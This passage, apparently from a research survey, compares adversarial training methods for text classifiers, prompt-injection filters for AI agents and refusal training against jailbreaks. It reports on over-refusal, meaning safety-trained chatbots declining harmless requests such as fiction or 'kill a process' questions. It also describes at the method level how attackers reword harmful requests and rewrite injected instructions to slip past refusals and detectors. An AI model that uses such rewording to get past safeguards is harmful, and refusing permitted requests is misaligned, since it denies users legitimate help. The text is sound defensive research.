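| Rewritten German voice requests | Lower perplexity than four other attacks | −1.0 | – |
| Back-translation | Machine translation of whole texts | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemma 3 paraphrases on the reranker | Instructions to read naturally | +0.7 | +0.8 |

Accuracy does not rise steadily down the table. Embedding perturbations and modern paraphrases both helped the reranker, but most of the methods between them in the table had little effect or made it worse. Similarly, in 2019, SPGD had a smaller perplexity gap than other embedding perturbations but gave no higher accuracy.

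Few of these comparisons hold the amount of altered text constant. A2T and A2T-MLM supplied the same number of examples under the same 10% limit, but may have changed different numbers of words within it. Ren and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed as perplexity rose, but their reviews aren't altered versions of existing text, so they have no perturbation size. Zhu and colleagues matched the number and size of steps, but only among methods that work on embeddings. Le and colleagues matched neither the number of examples nor the size of the changes.

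Tamber and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison for crude edits and HotFlip swaps, using one altered version of each text with one edit in it. The HotFlip examples used in training therefore had only one odd token each, which made them far more readable than the nonsense that the full attack produces. Paraphrases changed much more of each text, used a different penalty, and did not target the model's mistakes. A closer test would train the same model on HotFlip swaps and on readable swaps, with the same number of edits and the same rise in loss, after people had checked that the correct answers still applied.

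## Effects on robustness to attacks not used in training

Developers can train a classifier only on attacks they know about, but attackers can use others. Realistic alterations take longer to generate, which would be worthwhile if they protected better against unfamiliar attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, could provide the protection instead. In their tests on text, the realistic attack TextFooler took 0.7 seconds per example, while the unrealistic DeepWordBug, which misspells words, took 0.15. For malicious software, the realistic attack took 45 seconds and the unrealistic one 0.002.

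### Misspellings against synonyms

The text experiment used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review snippets (Rotten Tomatoes), tweets that are offensive or inoffensive (Tweet Offensive) and news articles sorted by topic (AG News). Each adversarially trained model made one pass through the ordinary text, then four passes through altered text. One version saw DeepWordBug's misspellings, such as "pKorly executed comedy" for "poorly executed comedy". The other saw TextFooler's synonym swaps, such as "faintly executed comedy". Dyrmishi and colleagues then attacked the models with TextFooler and with PWWS, a second synonym-swapping attack that neither version had trained on:

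| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Accuracy under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | Ordinary | 83.68% | 5.49% | 12.22% |
| | Misspellings | 83.40% | 9.34% | 19.57% |
| | Synonyms | 80.49% | 17.72% | 27.51% |
| Tweet Offensive | Ordinary | 81.04% | 11.56% | 18.45% |
| | Misspellings | 77.11% | 19.20% | 28.01% |
| | Synonyms | 78.47% | 43.21% | 44.95% |
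| AG News | Ordinary | 89.60% | 16.07% | 32.37% |
| | Misspellings | 89.80% | 17.29% | 39.87% |
| | Synonyms | 89.90% | 26.14% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings and training on synonyms both improved robustness to PWWS, but synonyms helped more on every dataset. The improvement from misspellings was 36% to 56% as large as the improvement from synonyms. Against TextFooler it was only 12% to 31% as large, though the synonym-trained model had an advantage there because its training had included that attack.

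Dyrmishi and colleagues generated more misspellings by extending the training from 5 passes to 20. Accuracy under attack fluctuated but never reached the level that training with synonyms had achieved in 5 passes.

Neither kind of training was consistently better for clean accuracy. Training on misspellings did better on film reviews, training on synonyms did better on tweets, and the two differed by one article on the 1,000 news articles. Dyrmishi and colleagues call the effect on clean accuracy negligible, but that understates it. Compared with ordinary training, synonym training misclassified 34 more of the 1,066 film-review snippets, and misspelling training misclassified 52 more of the 1,324 tweets.

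### How realistic the synonyms were

Dyrmishi and colleagues classed synonym swaps as realistic because the swaps can, in principle, satisfy the four constraints of Morris and colleagues. As a check, they ran the successful adversarial examples through a spelling and grammar service, which filtered out 87.4% of those from DeepWordBug and 7.31% of those from TextFooler.

This check does little to show whether a person would have written the text. TextFooler inserts dictionary words, so a spell-checker will rarely flag them, even when they sound odd. Three of the same researchers later surveyed 378 readers, who suspected most of the texts that TextFooler and PWWS had altered.

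Spell-checkers also correct many altered spellings that people really use. For *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) inserted altered spellings found on social media into online comments, and crowdworkers approved 1,339 of the resulting sentences. Four spelling correctors restored the original word in 58% to 76% of cases, so a high rate of correction does not show that a misspelling is unrealistic. The 2022 experiment is better described as comparing misspellings with synonym swaps than as comparing unrealistic text with realistic text.

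### Why misspellings protected less

To explain the gap, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the vectors that the classifier's last layer produced for each altered text. TextFooler's examples had a higher dispersion score, by 71.7% for positive film reviews and by 6% to 104% for the other classes they measured. They concluded that misspellings leave part of the model's vulnerable region unexplored.

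The score is the sum of the distances from each example to the centre of its group, so it depends on the number of examples as well as their spread. At an average distance of 50, 1,000 examples score 50,000 and 1,500 examples score 75,000. TextFooler would therefore score higher than DeepWordBug if it succeeded more often, even if its examples were no more spread out.

The two attacks moved the vectors in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 on film reviews and 0.92 on tweets. They also moved them by similar amounts. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured this with a ratio they call aggressiveness:

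$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x,\,x')}{D(x,\,x^{nn})}$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two vectors, $x'$ is the altered text, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest original text in the attack's target class that the model classifies correctly. A value of 0.8 means that the altered text is four fifths as far from the original as the nearest real example of the other class is. On film reviews, the averages were 0.90 for misspellings and 0.84 for synonyms; on tweets, they were 0.78 for misspellings and 0.80 for synonyms.

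Dyrmishi and colleagues think this resemblance is why misspellings gave some protection. But part of the resemblance would appear between any two successful attacks. Both have to push a text across the same boundary between two classes, and the model separates those classes in its last layer, so the attacks will tend to point the same way there.

### Realism or similarity to the test attack

A simpler explanation for the advantage of synonyms is that TextFooler, the attack used in training, closely resembles PWWS, the attack used in testing, because both replace words with synonyms. The experiment varied realism and similarity to the test attack together, so either could account for the result.

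Attacking the same models with misspellings would help to show whether the protection comes from realism or from similarity between the training and test attacks. If it comes from realism, training on synonyms should protect better there too, whereas training on misspellings should protect better if similarity is the cause.

Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, made comparisons of this kind. They trained RoBERTa and BERT on ordinary text together with the output of one attack, then measured accuracy on text from a different attack. These are averages over five datasets and over the training attacks they tried:

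| Test attack | RoBERTa, trained on word swaps | RoBERTa, trained on misspellings | BERT, trained on word swaps | BERT, trained on misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (words) | 60.5% | 56.2% | 59.3% | 56.8% |
| BAE (words) | 59.3% | 51.8% | 52.4% | 52.7% |
| PSO (words) | 60.0% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 56.3% |
| PWWS (words) | 62.0% | 65.4% | 55.3% | 59.9% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 62.4% | 63.9% | 57.8% | 66.3% |
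| TextBugger (mainly characters) | 62.8% | 67.6% | 60.8% | 66.9% |

Training on misspellings protected both models better against both misspelling attacks than training on word swaps did. The results against word-swap attacks were evenly split, with four comparisons favouring each kind of training. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training on word swaps protects better because word swaps are more realistic. The similarity between training and test attacks explains the misspelling results well but the word-swap results only partly.

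Nguyen and Le found that both models did better against PWWS when trained on misspellings than on TextFooler's swaps, the opposite of what Dyrmishi and colleagues had found. The difference may come from the training method, because Dyrmishi and colleagues used only altered text in the last four passes. When Nguyen and Le trained on altered text alone, RoBERTa scored 68.2% against PWWS with TextFooler's swaps and 64.7% with misspellings. BERT still did slightly better with misspellings, at 65.5% compared with 63.5%.

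### Fluent rewrites that protect only against themselves

A generator that rewrites whole reviews provides another test, because its output differs from both misspellings and synonym swaps. In *CAT-Gen*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) built one for Amazon reviews. It changes the product category, which should not affect the sentiment label. An encoder and decoder learn to reproduce reviews, and a separate product-category classifier then guides the decoder towards a different category. For each review, the method tries every other category and keeps the rewrite that gives the sentiment classifier the highest loss. A review that praised a "good fluffy, southern mystery" became one that praised "good fabric, no thin".

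The rewrites had lower perplexity than the output of TextFooler and the older genetic attack under two of three language models. Under the third, TextFooler's output scored slightly better than the rewrites (337 against 359). Wang and colleagues added each attack's examples to the training set of a convolutional network, then measured its accuracy on ordinary reviews and on 1,000 held-out examples from each attack:

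| Added training text | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler | Genetic attack | Category rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic attack | 92.2% | 86.4% | 94.6% | 51.2% |
| Category rewrites | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.4% | 92.5% |

Training on the rewrites, which were more fluent than TextFooler's examples, gave less protection against unfamiliar attacks. It raised accuracy on further rewrites by 43 points but changed accuracy on the two synonym attacks by less than a point. Training on TextFooler's examples raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the genetic attack and by 3.4 points on the rewrites.

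The synonym attacks left limited room for improvement. All the test examples had fooled the original classifier, but the same network, retrained without any adversarial text, classified 84.7% of TextFooler's examples correctly. Those examples exploited quirks of the original trained network, whereas about half of the rewrites still fooled the retrained one.

The 43-point gain may also overstate what the network learned about sentiment. Wang and colleagues assumed that changing the product in a review doesn't change its label, but their generator changed other words too. In one positive review of a knife, "only switched because" became "only problem because". If some rewrites did become negative, a network could score well by learning to repeat the generator's labelling mistakes.

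### How far protection spreads

Protection sometimes extends to quite different attacks. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) describes a defence in which a separate model rewrites each input before it reaches the classifier. The rewriter was trained only on TextFooler's synonym swaps, but it also improved robustness to attacks that alter characters. It helped less against BAE, even though BAE also replaces words. The paper suggests this is because BAE takes its replacements from a masked language model. Evidently, two attacks can both change words without being very similar.

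The protection spam filters gain from training can vary widely with the kind of attack. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* compares filters trained on every attack with filters trained on only some. The restricted filters were at most 2.3 points worse on five new attacks from families they had trained on, but 4.0 points worse on an attack that reorders characters and 19.8 points worse on one that changes the text's encoding. Realism did not predict protection in Tamber and colleagues' search and reward models either. Training on nonsensical token swaps protected those models against readable swaps better than training on natural paraphrases did.

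### Evidence from network traffic and malware

Realism is easier to define in other fields. In a record of network traffic, for example, the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections multiplied by the bytes per connection. Dyrmishi and colleagues used such rules to compare two attacks on detectors of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The examples from the realistic attack, FENCE, obeyed every rule they checked, while none of the examples from the unrealistic attack, PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps, obeyed them all.

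Training with PGD nevertheless raised the detectors' accuracy under FENCE attack to 100% on three datasets, from 0%, 84.85% and 70.84%. Training with FENCE itself achieved the same. PGD training reduced ordinary performance less than FENCE training did. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured ordinary performance by the area under the ROC curve (the probability that the detector gives a random botnet record a higher score than a random normal one). On the third dataset, this was 79.96% after ordinary training, 78.75% after PGD training and 71.91% after FENCE training.

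The two attacks exploited the same weakness. PGD changed every feature it could and FENCE changed only a few, but both made their largest change to the same measure of outgoing traffic. The direction of their changes was also similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.97.

The malware detector gave a very different result. Here the realistic attack, AIMED, modifies actual program files and checks that they still run. The others alter only the numerical features that the detector reads, and one of them comes in two versions, with and without rules about which combinations of features are possible:

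| Training examples | Share obeying the rules | Accuracy under the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| Genetic search without rules | 2% | 75.35% |
| Genetic search with rules | 100% | 75.75% |
| The realistic attack itself | 100% | 95.24% |

Adding the rules made the examples more realistic but changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about four of the 1,069 malicious files. Quadrupling the number of examples made no difference. Only training on the attack used in the test provided real protection, so the experiment gives no evidence that realistic examples protect a model against attacks not used in training.

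Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that unrealistic examples are useful when they alter the same features as the realistic attack, in a similar direction and to a similar extent. Their results for network traffic and malware fit this conclusion. For malware, the unrealistic examples had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 with the realistic attack, which moved its examples thousands of times further by the aggressiveness measure. These figures are not directly comparable with those for text, because the researchers compared input features for malware and network traffic but compared the classifier's final vectors for text, where successful attacks are bound to look more alike.

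### Alterations that people had written

DeepWordBug and TextFooler follow rules that researchers invented. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, instead collected over 600,000 altered spellings from about 18 million texts, mostly online comments. Their system, ANTHRO, groups words that sound alike, such as "dirty" and "dirrrty". To alter a word, it retrieves spellings from the same group that differ by only a few characters. To attack a classifier, it replaces the most influential words in turn, each with the human spelling that most reduces the score of the correct label.

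Le and colleagues also tested how many altered words from each attack appear in real comments. Starting from a list of offensive words, they generated every alteration each attack could produce and searched for them in 34 million online news comments. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's alterations, 7.1% of TextBugger's and 0.27% of DeepWordBug's. This measures realism much more directly than a spell-checker does. The DeepWordBug figure may not apply to the experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, because Le and colleagues describe a version that substitutes look-alike characters, while the version in that experiment replaced letters.

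Crowdworkers and professional annotators compared pairs of altered comments, one from ANTHRO and one from TextBugger. They chose ANTHRO's significantly more often, both as closer to the original meaning and as more likely to have been written by a person.

For adversarial training, Le and colleagues collected alterations from a separate set of news comments, so the defender did not have the attacker's list. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded against BERT on three kinds of abusive text:

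| Training | Toxic comments | Hate speech | Cyberbullying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72% | 82% | 71% |
| With human-written alterations | 41% | 30% | 35% |

Adversarial training also protected against new human spellings, but much less against artificial ones. When the attacker combined ANTHRO with TextBugger's alterations, adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate only from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying. A model that processed words only by their sound resisted ANTHRO even better, with attack success rates of 2% to 15%, but the combined attack succeeded against it 86% of the time on toxic comments.

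Le and colleagues also compared their adversarially trained BERT with Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores comments for toxicity. They took 200 toxic comments and replaced words at random with human-written alterations. Perspective API's score fell from 0.95 on the original comments to 0.90 with a quarter of each comment altered and 0.82 with half altered. The adversarially trained BERT's score stayed fairly steady.

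Le and colleagues call this score precision, which is the share of flagged comments that are actually toxic. But they also say that all the comments are toxic, which would make precision always 1, so the score is presumably the share of toxic comments that the model recognised. A model could do well on such a test by treating any strange spelling as a sign of toxicity. They also did not train a model on artificial misspellings for comparison, so their results show that human-written alterations are useful, but not that they are more useful than artificial ones.

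### Filtering for quality

One way to avoid the confound is to keep the attacks the same and vary only the quality of their output. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 versions of existing attacks against toxicity detectors and collected about 937,000 altered comments. They removed duplicates, then used automatic checks to discard comments that were ungrammatical, unnatural or no longer toxic, which left about 265,000. In human-rated samples, the share of natural comments rose from 79.6% to 86.0%, and the share still toxic rose from 88.5% to 94.2%.

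They trained two detectors on the filtered comments and on an equal number of random unfiltered ones, then tested both on held-out filtered comments:

| Detector | Training | F1 on ordinary comments | Altered toxic comments missed | Altered harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Ordinary | 81.38% | 74.99% | 56.38% |
| | Unfiltered | 79.24% | 16.55% | 76.31% |
| | Filtered | 80.41% | 14.58% | 75.05% |
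| Detoxify | Ordinary | 84.04% | 54.28% | 1.59% |
| | Unfiltered | 82.61% | 22.92% | 23.81% |
| | Filtered | 82.82% | 23.25% | 23.02% |

Filtering made little difference to robustness. It helped DistilBERT by two points and slightly hurt Detoxify, even though the test comments had passed the same filter. Filtered text reduced F1 less (by 1.0 points instead of 2.1 for DistilBERT), perhaps because fewer of its labels were wrong. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that are flagged. The comparison is a weak test of realism because the filter raised naturalness by only six points. The test comments also came from the same 25 attacks used in training, so the comparison doesn't measure robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

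The last column shows a drawback that measures of attack success leave out. All the altered comments in training were toxic, so the detectors partly learned to flag alteration itself. Adding a balanced set of altered harmless comments largely corrected this for Detoxify, reducing false alarms from 23.02% to 3.97%, while the share of toxic comments it missed hardly changed.

### Perturbed vectors against paraphrases

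A 2026 experiment compared perturbations that correspond to no text with natural rewording. AI agents read web pages, emails and other material that strangers can edit, and some of it contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a small classifier that removes suspicious sentences before the agent sees them. It represents each sentence $s_j$ in a document $s$ by two vectors:

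$$\phi(s_j) \quad\text{and}\quad \phi([q;s])-\phi([q;s_{-j}])$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed language model that turns text into a vector, $q$ is the user's request, and $s_{-j}$ is the document without that sentence. The second vector captures how much the sentence changes the document's meaning, which helps reveal an instruction unrelated to the request.

Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on a weighted sum of its losses on original and altered examples, $(1-\alpha)L_{\text{original}}+\alpha L_{\text{altered}}$. In one version, they altered the vectors of malicious sentences with a single gradient step that raised the loss. In the other, they used paraphrases by a DeepSeek model told to keep the attacker's goal and write in seven styles.

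The test attack was stronger than either. A Gemini model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using feedback on how the previous attempt had fared against the defended agent. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks, this attack succeeded 52.5% of the time against an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini. With the classifier but no adversarial training, it succeeded 8.0% of the time, and the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks when there was no attack. Adversarial training gave these results:

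| Weight $\alpha$ | Perturbed vectors, tasks completed | Perturbed vectors, attacks succeeding | Paraphrases, tasks completed | Paraphrases, attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 57.7% | 6.6% | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.0% | 1.9% | 24.6% | 0.0% |

At low weights the two methods gave almost the same results. At higher weights paraphrases stopped every attack, but they made the classifier delete so much harmless text that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Liu and colleagues report that the two trade-off curves were nearly the same, but that paraphrases usually preserved somewhat more of the agent's usefulness.

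Results on AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, were similar. Without adversarial training, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks and attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time. At a weight of 0.01, these figures were 24.7% and 6.9% with perturbed vectors, and 26.1% and 6.5% with paraphrases. Both methods made attacks slightly less successful, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The size of that drop is uncertain because the benchmark is noisy. When Liu and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold so that it should delete fewer sentences, the share of completed tasks fell from 36.7% to 23.3% instead of rising.

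The similarity confound should have favoured paraphrases here, since the test attack also reworded instructions. Their advantage was still small, which is some of the clearer evidence that protection against realistic attacks does not require realistic training examples. The perturbed vectors had a different advantage, because they were chosen using the gradient to be difficult for the current classifier, while Liu and colleagues generated the paraphrases in advance without checking whether they fooled it. Paraphrases selected for difficulty might have done better.

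## Realistic prompts in the safety training of language models

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some users look for wordings that the training didn't cover. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots on natural prompts of this kind, chosen for their effectiveness, and also perturbed the embeddings. This combined the two kinds of training example that Liu and colleagues had tested separately.

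### Refusal as a label

Refusing resembles classification because the model must separate requests it should answer from requests it should not. A reworded harmful request is then an adversarial example, because its purpose is unchanged and the model should still refuse it. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks, prompts that get past a refusal, as failures of invariance. Its method trains a model to give a reworded request the same refusal it would give the plain one.

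The start of a model's reply also tends to determine whether the rest is harmful. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Even a model without such training becomes less harmful if someone starts its reply with words like "I cannot".

The resemblance ends with requests that have both harmless and harmful uses. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, put one technical question about igniting fireworks to OpenAI's o3 in two wordings. The model answered the neutral version in full and refused the more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information. For GPT-5, they therefore rewarded each reply by

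$$r = h\cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with $h=0.9$ and $s=0$ earns nothing. A flat refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ earns 0.1, and a refusal that offers safe alternatives might earn 0.5. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, this training made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety on plainly malicious requests about the same.

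The aim is therefore a safe output, not an unchanged label. A model that answers a reworded harmful request with harmless general information has not failed, even though it did not refuse. If the rewording removes the harmful purpose, refusing is a mistake. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) adds that, for agents, refusing prevents harm only when the harm lies in the text itself. An agent can also do damage by completing a legitimate task in a way that exceeds its authority.

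Hu and colleagues studied only harmful text. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic judge scored the reply above 0.5 for harmfulness, so they too measured the output.

### Working back from the reply to the prompt

Most language models generate text from left to right, which makes it easy to sample a reply to a given prompt but hard to sample a prompt for a given reply. A diffusion language model instead starts from blanks and fills them in over many rounds, in any order. It learns the joint distribution of prompts and replies, so a researcher can supply the reply and have the model fill in the prompt. Given the reply "Bake it for 30 minutes and let it cool before icing", it might produce "How do I make a sponge cake?"

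Hu and colleagues did this for harmful replies. For each one they generated 1,000 prompts with a diffusion model called LLaDA, and kept the 16 that made the chatbot likeliest to give that reply. They then perturbed the prompts' embeddings while training the chatbot:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(x+\delta,\,y;\theta)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is a harmful reply, $x$ a generated prompt and $\delta$ the perturbation of its embeddings. The loss $L$ is high when the chatbot favours the harmful reply over a refusal. A further term keeps replies to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. The outer average is meant to cover the requests people might make, and Hu and colleagues justify this with the total-variation bound. The inner maximum covers the worst case near each prompt.

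The inner step follows *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, which perturbs a chatbot's embeddings instead of searching for altered text. Hu and colleagues took 20 gradient steps per prompt for one chatbot and 40 for the other. They set the maximum shift to ten million, which is so high that only the number and size of the steps seem to have limited the shift. The training inputs started as natural prompts but did not have to stay close to them.

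### What each part contributed

Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, both small models from 2024. They ran five attacks and counted a harmful behaviour as broken if any attempt succeeded. The strongest earlier method in their comparison was *MixAT*, which trains on altered text and embedding perturbations together. These are the results for Llama3-8B. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered:

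| Training | Broken by generated prompts | By random typographic changes | By a language model's rewrites | By gradient-chosen tokens | By at least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98% | 99% | 30% | 39% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embedding perturbations only | 88% | 0% | 13% | 4% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 77% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Natural prompts only | 23% | 88% | 13% | 20% | 88% | 53.6% |
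| Natural prompts and embedding perturbations | 32% | 0% | 8% | 8% | 36% | 46.4% |

The fifth attack, which repeats the plain request 1,000 times, broke at most 4% of behaviours after any of these kinds of training. On Qwen2.5-14B, the combined method lowered the share of behaviours broken by at least one attack to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT.

Training on natural prompts without embedding perturbations left 88% of behaviours open to attack, the same share as training on embedding perturbations without natural prompts. The model trained on natural prompts resisted other generated prompts but was vulnerable to scrambled words and odd capitals, while the reverse was true of the model trained on perturbed embeddings.

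The combined method's whole advantage over MixAT is due to the test on generated prompts, which come from the same kind of generator as its training data. On Llama3-8B, the other four attacks together broke between 4% and 10% of behaviours for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for the combined method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the ranges were 5–7% and 5–8%. Training on generated prompts clearly closes a gap that earlier methods left open, but there is no sign in these figures that it helps against other attacks more than MixAT does.

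### Likely replies and likely prompts

One of Hu and colleagues' experiments appears to test realism directly. They trained one model on the 16 generated prompts with the highest likelihood for each behaviour and another on the 16 with the lowest, adjusting the training so that both answered harmless requests equally often. The model trained on high-likelihood prompts resisted generated prompts on 78% of behaviours, compared with 39% for the other. Training on a single high-likelihood prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still better than training on 16 low-likelihood ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the region of natural attacks.

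The ranking used only the likelihood $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the harmful reply given the prompt, whereas perplexity measures $p(x)$, the probability of the prompt itself. By the same use of Bayes' rule as for Barham and Feizi's class-conditional model, the generator tends to produce prompts that are both ordinary and likely to lead to the reply. "How do I make a sponge cake?" and "Who won the match last night?" are both ordinary questions, but only the first makes baking instructions a likely reply. A string of nonsense found by gradient search can have a very high perplexity and still make one particular reply very likely.

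*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) notes that both sets of prompts came from the same generator, whose output reportedly has low perplexity. The weak prompts may therefore have read as naturally as the strong ones, so the experiment shows that effective prompts make better training examples, which is a finding about difficulty rather than realism. Some of the weak prompts may not have asked for the harmful content, in which case refusal was the wrong label to train on. A test of realism would compare prompts that make the harmful reply equally likely but differ in perplexity.

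The number of prompts mattered too. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of prompts per behaviour from one to 16, the success rate of generated prompts against Llama3-8B fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at around 40%. The added prompts were all natural, so the improvement came from their quantity and variety.

### Retests with other attacks

The results held up only partly when another group tested the released models. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) found that at least one attack broke 47% of behaviours on the Llama model and 44% on the Qwen model. Hu and colleagues had reported 36% for Llama and 18% for Qwen.

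Most of the difference comes from the attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Its success rate was 38% instead of 8% on Llama, and 35% instead of 0% on Qwen. Akhondzadeh and colleagues evidently ran a stronger version, because their attack also succeeded much more often against the original models (70% instead of 30%, and 92% instead of 45%). Generated prompts succeeded on only 15% and 11% of behaviours.

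A language model wrote these rewrites, so they are presumably fluent too. Training on natural prompts from one source thus left both models two to three times as vulnerable to rewrites from another source. The training still gave some protection. Akhondzadeh and colleagues retested two older defences on Llama, but not MixAT, and the rewriting attack broke 48% and 56% of behaviours under them.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, used Hu and colleagues' method as a baseline and tested it with seven attacks, none of them based on the diffusion generator. The scores below, averaged over the seven attacks, measure how specific and convincing the harmful replies were, on a scale from 0 to 100:

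| Model | Original | Best of three older methods | Hu and colleagues' method | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 8.9 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 11.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

Hu and colleagues' method was slightly better than the older ones on all three models. It also led to fewer refusals of harmless requests than they did, though Llama-3-8B still refused 27.4% of them, up from 10.0% for the original model. This is modest support for natural prompts, much weaker than the drop from 77% to 36% would suggest.

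The method that did best here, from Chen and colleagues, adds vectors to the model's internal representation of a plain harmful request rather than producing text. They choose vectors that each change the model's behaviour strongly and in a different way. The 64 most dissimilar vectors protected Qwen as well as the full set of 512, which suggests that the protection comes from variety among the vectors. Chen and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so they may have tuned their own more carefully.

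### Rewrites found by trial and error

An attacker model can also learn to write natural prompts by trial and error. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one to reword harmful requests without showing it any known jailbreaks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the refusal and one for obtaining what the original request asked for, so a rewording that always gets past the refusal but keeps only a tenth of the original purpose earns at most 0.1. The second score serves as a label check, which most word-swapping attacks lack.

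They then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse the successful rewrites. This reduced its harmfulness score, averaged over five other attacks and two sets of requests, by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The same training with prompts from PAIR, an established attack that also uses a language model to rewrite requests, reduced the score by only 28.6%, even though PAIR was one of the five test attacks.

This comparison is well controlled, since only the source of the training prompts changed. But both sources produce fluent rewrites, so it provides little evidence about the effect of realism. The result is more likely due to the learned attacker finding a wider range of approaches, or approaches more like those in the other test attacks.

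Harmful prompts may not be necessary for safety training. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes adversarial training on fewer than 100 statements about desirable personality traits, none of them harmful requests. After this training, refusal rates on six sets of harmful requests were 2.6 times better than the baseline's.

### The cost to harmless requests

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of clean accuracy is how well it handles ordinary requests. Training on natural prompts did not clearly improve this. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama3-8B scored 63.8% before Hu and colleagues' training and 63.9% after it, while Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 78.9% to 77.3%.

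The larger drawback appeared on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The share that Llama3-8B answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, a drop of 49 requests. Methods that used only embedding perturbations had nearly the same effect, so the drop was not specific to natural prompts. Training on natural prompts alone lowered the share only to 53.6%, but it also protected the model far less. Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured a steeper fall with their own judge, from 80.0% to 42.4% on Llama and from 84.0% to 50.0% on Qwen.

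They also found that the Qwen model had learned one sentence more than a general habit of refusing. Out of 100,000 replies to harmful requests, 99.66% were identical, whereas the original model's most common reply made up 0.03%. Training had made other ways of refusing much less probable. When they supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer, the model no longer refused directly and often stopped short or repeated itself. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) likewise reports that safety datasets with diverse prompts tend to contain only a few kinds of reply, and suggests that more varied data may have limited effect.

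Akhondzadeh and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on its own replies to prompts altered by an attack. At each point in a reply, the model is trained towards what it would have written next had it seen the plain request. This reduced the share of harmful behaviours that at least one attack could elicit to 8% on Llama and 14% on Qwen, although the training had included the same types of attack as the test. Needless refusals remained a problem, since the Qwen model answered only 31.2% of the XSTest requests. After one round of training, Llama answered 75.6% of the XSTest requests when the training included harmless requests and none when it did not.

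Markasserithodi and colleagues show how natural training prompts can cause needless refusals. Their attacker often presented harmful requests as fiction or role-play, and the trained model began to refuse harmless requests involving fiction too. It refused none of 100 everyday requests, but answered only 44.4% of XSTest prompts. It answered 24 of 25 questions about public figures, but only 2 of 25 harmless requests set in games, stories and similar contexts. A harmful prompt that closely resembles ordinary writing shares most of its features with harmless prompts, so a model trained to refuse it can easily learn to refuse them as well.
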